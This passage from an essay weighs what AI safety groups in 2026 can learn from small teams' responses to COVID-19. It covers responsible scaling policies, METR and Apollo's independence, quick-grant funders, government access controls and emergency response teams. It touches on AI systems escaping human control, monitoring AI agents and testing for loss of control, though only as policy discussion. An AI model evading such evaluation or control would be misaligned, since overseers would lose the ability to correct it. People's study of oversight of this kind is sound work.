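Small groups have also shaped the rules that companies set themselves. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and tests for them regularly. It also commits to having specific precautions in place before a model reaches those capabilities, and to stopping development if the precautions aren't ready.

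| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first such policy and credits METR's team with originating the framework. METR explains the idea publicly a week later. |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. |
| February 2025 | METR lists policies from eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. |
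| September 2025 | California passes a law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. |

The idea went from a small team's proposal to a legal duty in about two years. METR clearly influenced the first step, since Anthropic acknowledged its help, but it deserves less of the credit for the later steps in the table. Researchers from several companies and universities had proposed testing models for extreme risks in May 2023, and the British government pressed companies to publish their policies before its summit that autumn. SB 53 had its own campaigners, including the youth-led group Encode, and followed a stricter bill that California's governor had vetoed in 2024. Some companies would most likely have adopted frameworks like these anyway, but later and in less similar forms.

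The frameworks still leave companies a lot of room for judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. SB 53 requires a company to have a framework but doesn't settle who is right when the company and an evaluator interpret a threshold differently.

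Other organizations train people for this sort of work. The best established is GovAI, a ten-year-old research group. Its alumni from 2025 went on to organizations including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### Quick grants for AI safety

New AI safety groups often need a small grant before a large foundation decides whether to fund them. Several funders make grants quickly, much as Fast Grants did for COVID-19 research.

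Lightspeed Grants opened in the summer of 2023 with about $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Applicants with an urgent need could ask for an answer within two weeks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn also largely finances, normally gives money in rounds that take months. Between rounds, it gives a number of people their own budgets to make "speculation grants" as they see fit. If the evaluators in the next full round like someone's choices, that person gets a bigger budget. This is a clever incentive, but it rewards guessing what the evaluators will approve, which may not be the same as choosing well.

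Manifund, a nonprofit funding website, also gives individuals budgets and publishes what they fund. In January 2025, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, awarded Epoch $200,000 through Manifund to pilot a new test. The blogger Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants, which gave about $1.5 million in its first round, less than two months after inviting applications. Only a few of the roughly 40 projects it funded in that round were about AI.

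All these schemes are slower than Fast Grants was at its fastest, and small compared with the main foundations. Lightspeed's first round was less than a quarter the size of Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch. Alexander has published updates from his grantees on how their projects turned out, which is more than most funders do. But these updates are self-reported, and none of the schemes seems to have followed up with the applicants it rejected.

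### How independent they are

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the companies they test. METR accepts none, though it uses large amounts of free model access. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from the companies' employees within limits, but its current rules forbid them. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks companies to pay the market rate, as they pay auditors. But it refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

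Apollo has since grown more commercial. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated social purpose, because it could not meet demand as a nonprofit. It now sells software for monitoring AI agents, so a company it evaluates could also become a customer.

METR's approach doesn't remove every conflict either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to METR, and Tallinn, the fund's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared office hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could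 revoke any authority METR has.

The point about authority is the strongest. An AI company can end or narrow a voluntary arrangement, as Apollo found, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The complaint about social ties is fair but harder to fix, because most people who understand these systems have worked with the people building them.

People also leave these groups for industry. In 2025 three researchers from Epoch founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, which upset some of Epoch's supporters. People move the other way too, and METR has hired at least one researcher from Anthropic. But a company can offer shares worth far more than a nonprofit's salary, so these groups can easily lose the experienced staff they most need.

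METR, an organization of a few dozen people, also has to protect information that interests the rivals of some of the world's richest companies. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither attack exposed sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

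Even a fully independent evaluator would lack established methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works in this field at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" safety claims is premature, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather have companies publish their evidence so that many researchers could argue over it.

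Governments have built their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million, more than ten times what METR spent in 2024, and tests leading models before release. It also partners with METR and donates to it. METR advises the EU's AI Office under a paid contract and belongs to a consortium that the US government set up to develop ways of testing AI. Some of this government work duplicates what the small groups do, but much of it uses their methods and former staff.

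## Whether AI safety has gaps that small actors can fill

Jan Kulveit left AI safety research for a year to run Epidemic Forecasting, and in 2022 he wrote several essays on what the pandemic could teach people worried about AI. One of them, *Hinges and crises*, argues that a few months of crisis can shape the future more than years of ordinary politics, because policies that nobody would normally consider become possible. In 2020 these included closed borders, stay-at-home orders and unconditional payments to much of the population. Outsiders can influence such decisions if they have a proposal ready and the right contacts, and they can prepare both in advance.

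### The case for learning from 2020

Governments have been slow to respond to AI, as they were to the virus. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the current US system for reviewing new models to the April 2026 announcement that Anthropic's Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Officials were reacting to a model that a company had already built. Britain's AI Security Institute began work earlier, in 2023.

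AI companies also leave useful public goods unmade, because none of them gains much by measuring its rivals fairly or publishing its own weaknesses. METR and Epoch do some of this work on budgets that are tiny compared with the companies'. Early work can also be cheap. For example, METR's team didn't need a laboratory to propose the kind of safety framework that California later required.

One reader of Kulveit's essay pointed to a similar argument Sammy Martin made in June 2020. Martin thought the pandemic showed that governments and ordinary people react to danger more strongly than many had expected, but only while the threat feels immediate. If that also holds for AI, outsiders should have their proposals ready before a frightening event, because officials may listen for only a few months afterwards.

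### Where the comparison breaks down

Kulveit limited the comparison to crises that unfold over weeks or years, that people can at least partly see, and that involve both governments and the general public. He expected the lessons to be much less useful if an AI system improved itself and escaped within hours. AI in late 2026 meets most of his conditions, but nobody knows whether the next serious failure will unfold over months or hours.

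Feedback is a bigger problem. In *Experimental longtermism* (2022), Kulveit and Leech describe how someone can work on AI safety for years, and then at some unknown time a catastrophe happens or doesn't. A VaccinateCA volunteer, by contrast, knew by the end of a phone call whether a pharmacy had vaccine. Kulveit worked on COVID-19 mainly because it let him test his ideas about the world, which AI safety rarely allowed.

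People in 2020 argued bitterly about masks, but nearly everyone also wanted fewer deaths. People who take AI's dangers seriously disagree even about whether to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the slowness of people and organizations to limit AI's effects, and they want far more work on helping society cope. Unlike a donor to Fast Grants, a donor to "AI safety" has to take a side in this dispute.

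Finally, a few companies control the AI models that outside researchers need to study. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, whereas the TOGETHER team could test fluvoxamine, a cheap generic drug, without any manufacturer's permission.

These differences affect some gaps much more than others.

| Gap | In 2020 | In AI safety in late 2026 | Who could fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
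| Money | Scientists waited months for grants | Billions promised, much of it by AI companies or a related foundation | Small funders with no stake in the companies |
| Information | No national count of tests or map of doses | Good data on released models, little on what happens inside companies | Small groups, where the facts are public |
| Testing | Too few tests for the virus | No settled way to test for loss of control | Evaluators with access, large firms and governments |
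| Permission | Regulators and ethics committees | Companies, and a federal framework nobody has published | Companies and legislators |
| Technical solutions | Vaccine methods and old drugs ready to try | No agreed way to align very capable AI | Mostly companies, with some outside researchers |
| Preparing society | Too little protective equipment | Critical services adopting AI faster than safeguards | Many organizations, including small ones |
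| Emergency response | Teams that volunteers improvised | Some forecasters, but no proven response team | A standing team, if officials will listen to it |

### Money from interested parties

*AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", 500 times what Fast Grants raised. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years. Together that would be at least $400 million a year, nearly 50 times what METR spent in 2024.

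Promises on this scale don't help a new group that needs $50,000 next week, so quick grants are still useful. But the field now mainly lacks money from people without a stake in the result. Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial reason to want the models it evaluates to stay on the market. A small donor can pay a critic of OpenAI or Anthropic without creating a conflict of interest, which neither company can do.

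### What outsiders can find out

VaccinateCA's method worked because pharmacists would tell a stranger whether they had vaccine in stock. AI companies won't tell outsiders about their unreleased models, and the US government has been secretive too. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the public can't tell which models the government's framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

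Small groups can still use the law. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to enforce its request for information about the framework. A lawsuit is much slower than calling a pharmacy, but it doesn't require any company's cooperation, and if it succeeds, everyone can read the result.

Released models are easier to study. Kapoor and colleagues have founded STABL, a nonprofit that plans to test AI frequently on long, messy tasks. In the first results, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Models are improving so fast that this result may not hold for long, and the group plans to repeat the tests on newer ones. This is close to what the COVID Tracking Project did, because the value comes from repeating the same measurement.

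### Access as a form of permission

Evaluators now depend on AI companies much as test developers depended on the FDA in 2020. Apollo Research argues for placing evaluators inside the companies, citing the recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to catch it.

Small actors can do without regulatory permission more easily than they can do without access. Helen Chu's team in Seattle already had the swabs and a working test, so it could break the rules and find the virus. An AI evaluator has nothing to test if the company denies it access. The FDA also had no financial interest in whether a test passed, while an AI company decides who may look for faults in its own product.

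The rules are vaguer as well. An applicant for an emergency use authorization could read the four legal conditions in advance, but Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet METR's six staff there work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They could hardly do the job any other way, but this makes them operationally dependent. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions.

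A law could make this a right rather than a favour. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build more powerful AI, by making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

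In response to Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) had argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry shouldn't police itself, least of all led by the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers this objection, but it would do so better if someone other than the companies chose and paid the evaluators.

The US government now also restricts access to some AI models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 says it does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interprets this as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", but points out that the same section orders a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, which a mandatory system would need. Later that month, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline.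 OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

That foundation leans right, but it agrees with the Center for American Progress that the "voluntary" system amounts to licensing. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath 2026) objects that the system relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. When the FDA turned down fluvoxamine, it published 25 pages of reasons that David Boulware could dispute, but outsiders can't dispute the AI framework because they haven't read it.

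Small evaluators don't need a licence because they don't release powerful models, but the government's decisions still affect what they can study. When Fable went offline, outside researchers who relied on public access lost their access.

### No vaccine to speed up

Much of the useful work in 2020 applied known methods sooner. Researchers knew how to run a drug trial, and the TOGETHER team needed money to start one. Researchers have no agreed method for alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what people intend, even when it is more capable than they are. More money can pay for more attempts to find a method, but there isn't yet an agreed one to put into practice.

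Alvea's fast methods worked for an existing type of vaccine but not for uncertain early science. Similarly, a small AI safety group is likely to do better at measuring a known danger or checking a company's safeguards than at solving alignment on a deadline.

Small teams can still have good ideas, and they can run some experiments with only a modest computer and a model that anyone can download. Testing whether an idea works on the most capable systems is harder, because only the AI companies have those systems and the computing power to retrain them. A small group therefore has to persuade a company to use its method before the method can protect anyone.

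### Preparing for AI to fail

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. By resilience they mean society's ability to withstand harm even when models are widely available and alignment is imperfect. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) suggest the need is urgent because American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

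This gap looks more like the gaps that small groups filled in 2020. A group that helps a water company practise running its pumps without AI doesn't need access to an unreleased model. The group can check the result in a day, and other water companies can copy the exercise. Home-made visors were useful for the same reasons.

The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion may soon make resilience much less neglected. But someone has to get the money to thousands of utilities and hospitals, and small groups could work out which exercises are worth funding. They would still need utility operators to cooperate.

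### Thirty to fifty people on call

Epidemic Forecasting had to find its people, money and legal structure in the middle of a pandemic. Kulveit and Leech's *Case for emergency response teams* (2022) proposes to set these up beforehand. The plan for ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, had several parts:

1. Between 30 and 50 reservists would keep their ordinary jobs. Each would have at least a 90% chance of being free at two days' notice.
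2. A dormant organization would already have legal status, money in the bank, and managers on call.
3. Someone would watch for emergencies and call out the team when a risk passed a threshold set in advance.
4. Every year the reservists would spend 7 to 14 days practising on an invented crisis or a small real one.

The emphasis on managers came from experience with Epidemic Forecasting, which had mainly lacked people who could both do research and run a project. It had worked only because its core members already knew each other.

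The plan has a weakness in an AI emergency because the people who know most about AI would probably be busy with the same emergency at METR, in government or at the companies. If 40 reservists each had a 90% chance of being free, about 36 should turn up, but in an AI emergency the number would probably be lower.

By October 2022 the project had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, but it then faded. The forecaster Nuño Sempere revived the idea with small donations through Manifund's *ALERT* page, and it became Sentinel. He liked the idea because it didn't require anyone to predict what form a catastrophe would take. Sentinel was still publishing in April 2026, and describes itself as a group of forecasters who search millions of news items for signs of global catastrophe.

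Detection has gone better than response. Sempere wrote that he was much more confident in his team's ability to foresee a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than in its ability to respond to one. Joel Becker, who offered the project $5,000, had been seriously worried that it would raise alarms and nobody would respond. One of ALERT's organizers thought that outside research and data rarely influence relations between great powers. That is a problem for AI, which is now a concern of the US and Chinese governments.

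False alarms could exhaust a team too. Suppose a suitable emergency comes once every five years, and forecasters decide each week whether to call out the reservists. If they are wrong in 2% of ordinary weeks, they will call the reservists away from their jobs for about five false alarms for every real emergency. The threshold for calling them out therefore has to be high, so the forecasters will miss some emergencies or notice them late.

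In a comment on the original proposal, one reader asked what such a team would do about AI and concluded that nobody had a good idea. Another reader said that informal networks of researchers had already come together quickly when the EU and the US were preparing AI rules and when Britain was planning a new resilience strategy, and that a larger group could do this more often.

A team that can gather quickly might help in a crisis like that of June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic's models offline on 12 June and they returned on 1 July. If the team had gathered in two days, it would have had over two weeks to explain the technical risk to officials and journalists, though it would have been too late to help in a crisis that lasted an afternoon.

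*Early-warning Forecasting Center*, by Linch Zhang, suggests a version that concentrates on forecasting. Zhang compares it to a hedge fund and would keep its predictions private by default. Privacy would make a mistaken warning less likely to start a panic, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to learn how often the forecasters were right. An unknown group with no public track record may struggle to get an official's attention.

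### How small groups could make things worse

The promoters of hydroxychloroquine also thought officials were too slow, and they persuaded the government to act on bad evidence. An AI safety group could do the same by presenting a contrived test result as proof of imminent disaster. Even if nobody acted on it, the public might take the next warning less seriously. A group can limit this risk by publishing its methods and saying how artificial the test was.

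False reassurance may be a greater danger. Gyges thinks the plan to put METR inside Anthropic is so inadequate that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. The accusation goes too far, given how much METR discloses about its own limits, but the concern behind it is sound. Suppose ten models are dangerous, and an official check would catch seven while an outside evaluator would catch six. If the government drops its check because the evaluator seems sufficient, the number of dangerous models released rises from three to four. If it keeps both checks, and their misses are independent, only about one is released.

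Safety work can also speed up AI development. Anthropic was founded to make AI safer, and Amodei's theory was that a careful company could lead the rest of the industry to adopt better practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. But he admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Small evaluators have a milder form of this problem, because a good test of what AI can't yet do gives developers something to aim at.

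### What would count as evidence

METR already produces one useful kind of record. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review and an updated one, listed the differences between them, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Nobody has a similar dated record of how the CDC changed its position on masks.

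However, a better report doesn't by itself make a model safer. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a release or closing a gap in its monitoring, with internal records showing that its own staff had missed the problem. For a forecasting group, the equivalent would be a public list of every alarm, with its date, whether it proved right, and who acted differently because of it.

A company could also test the value of evaluators directly. Suppose it has 40 internal projects that use AI agents, and it picks 20 at random for METR to review first. Three months later, it counts the serious problems found in each group. If there are 12 in the reviewed projects and four in the others, METR probably found about eight problems sooner than the company would have on its own. METR would need the company's consent to run this experiment, and a promise beforehand that it could publish the result.
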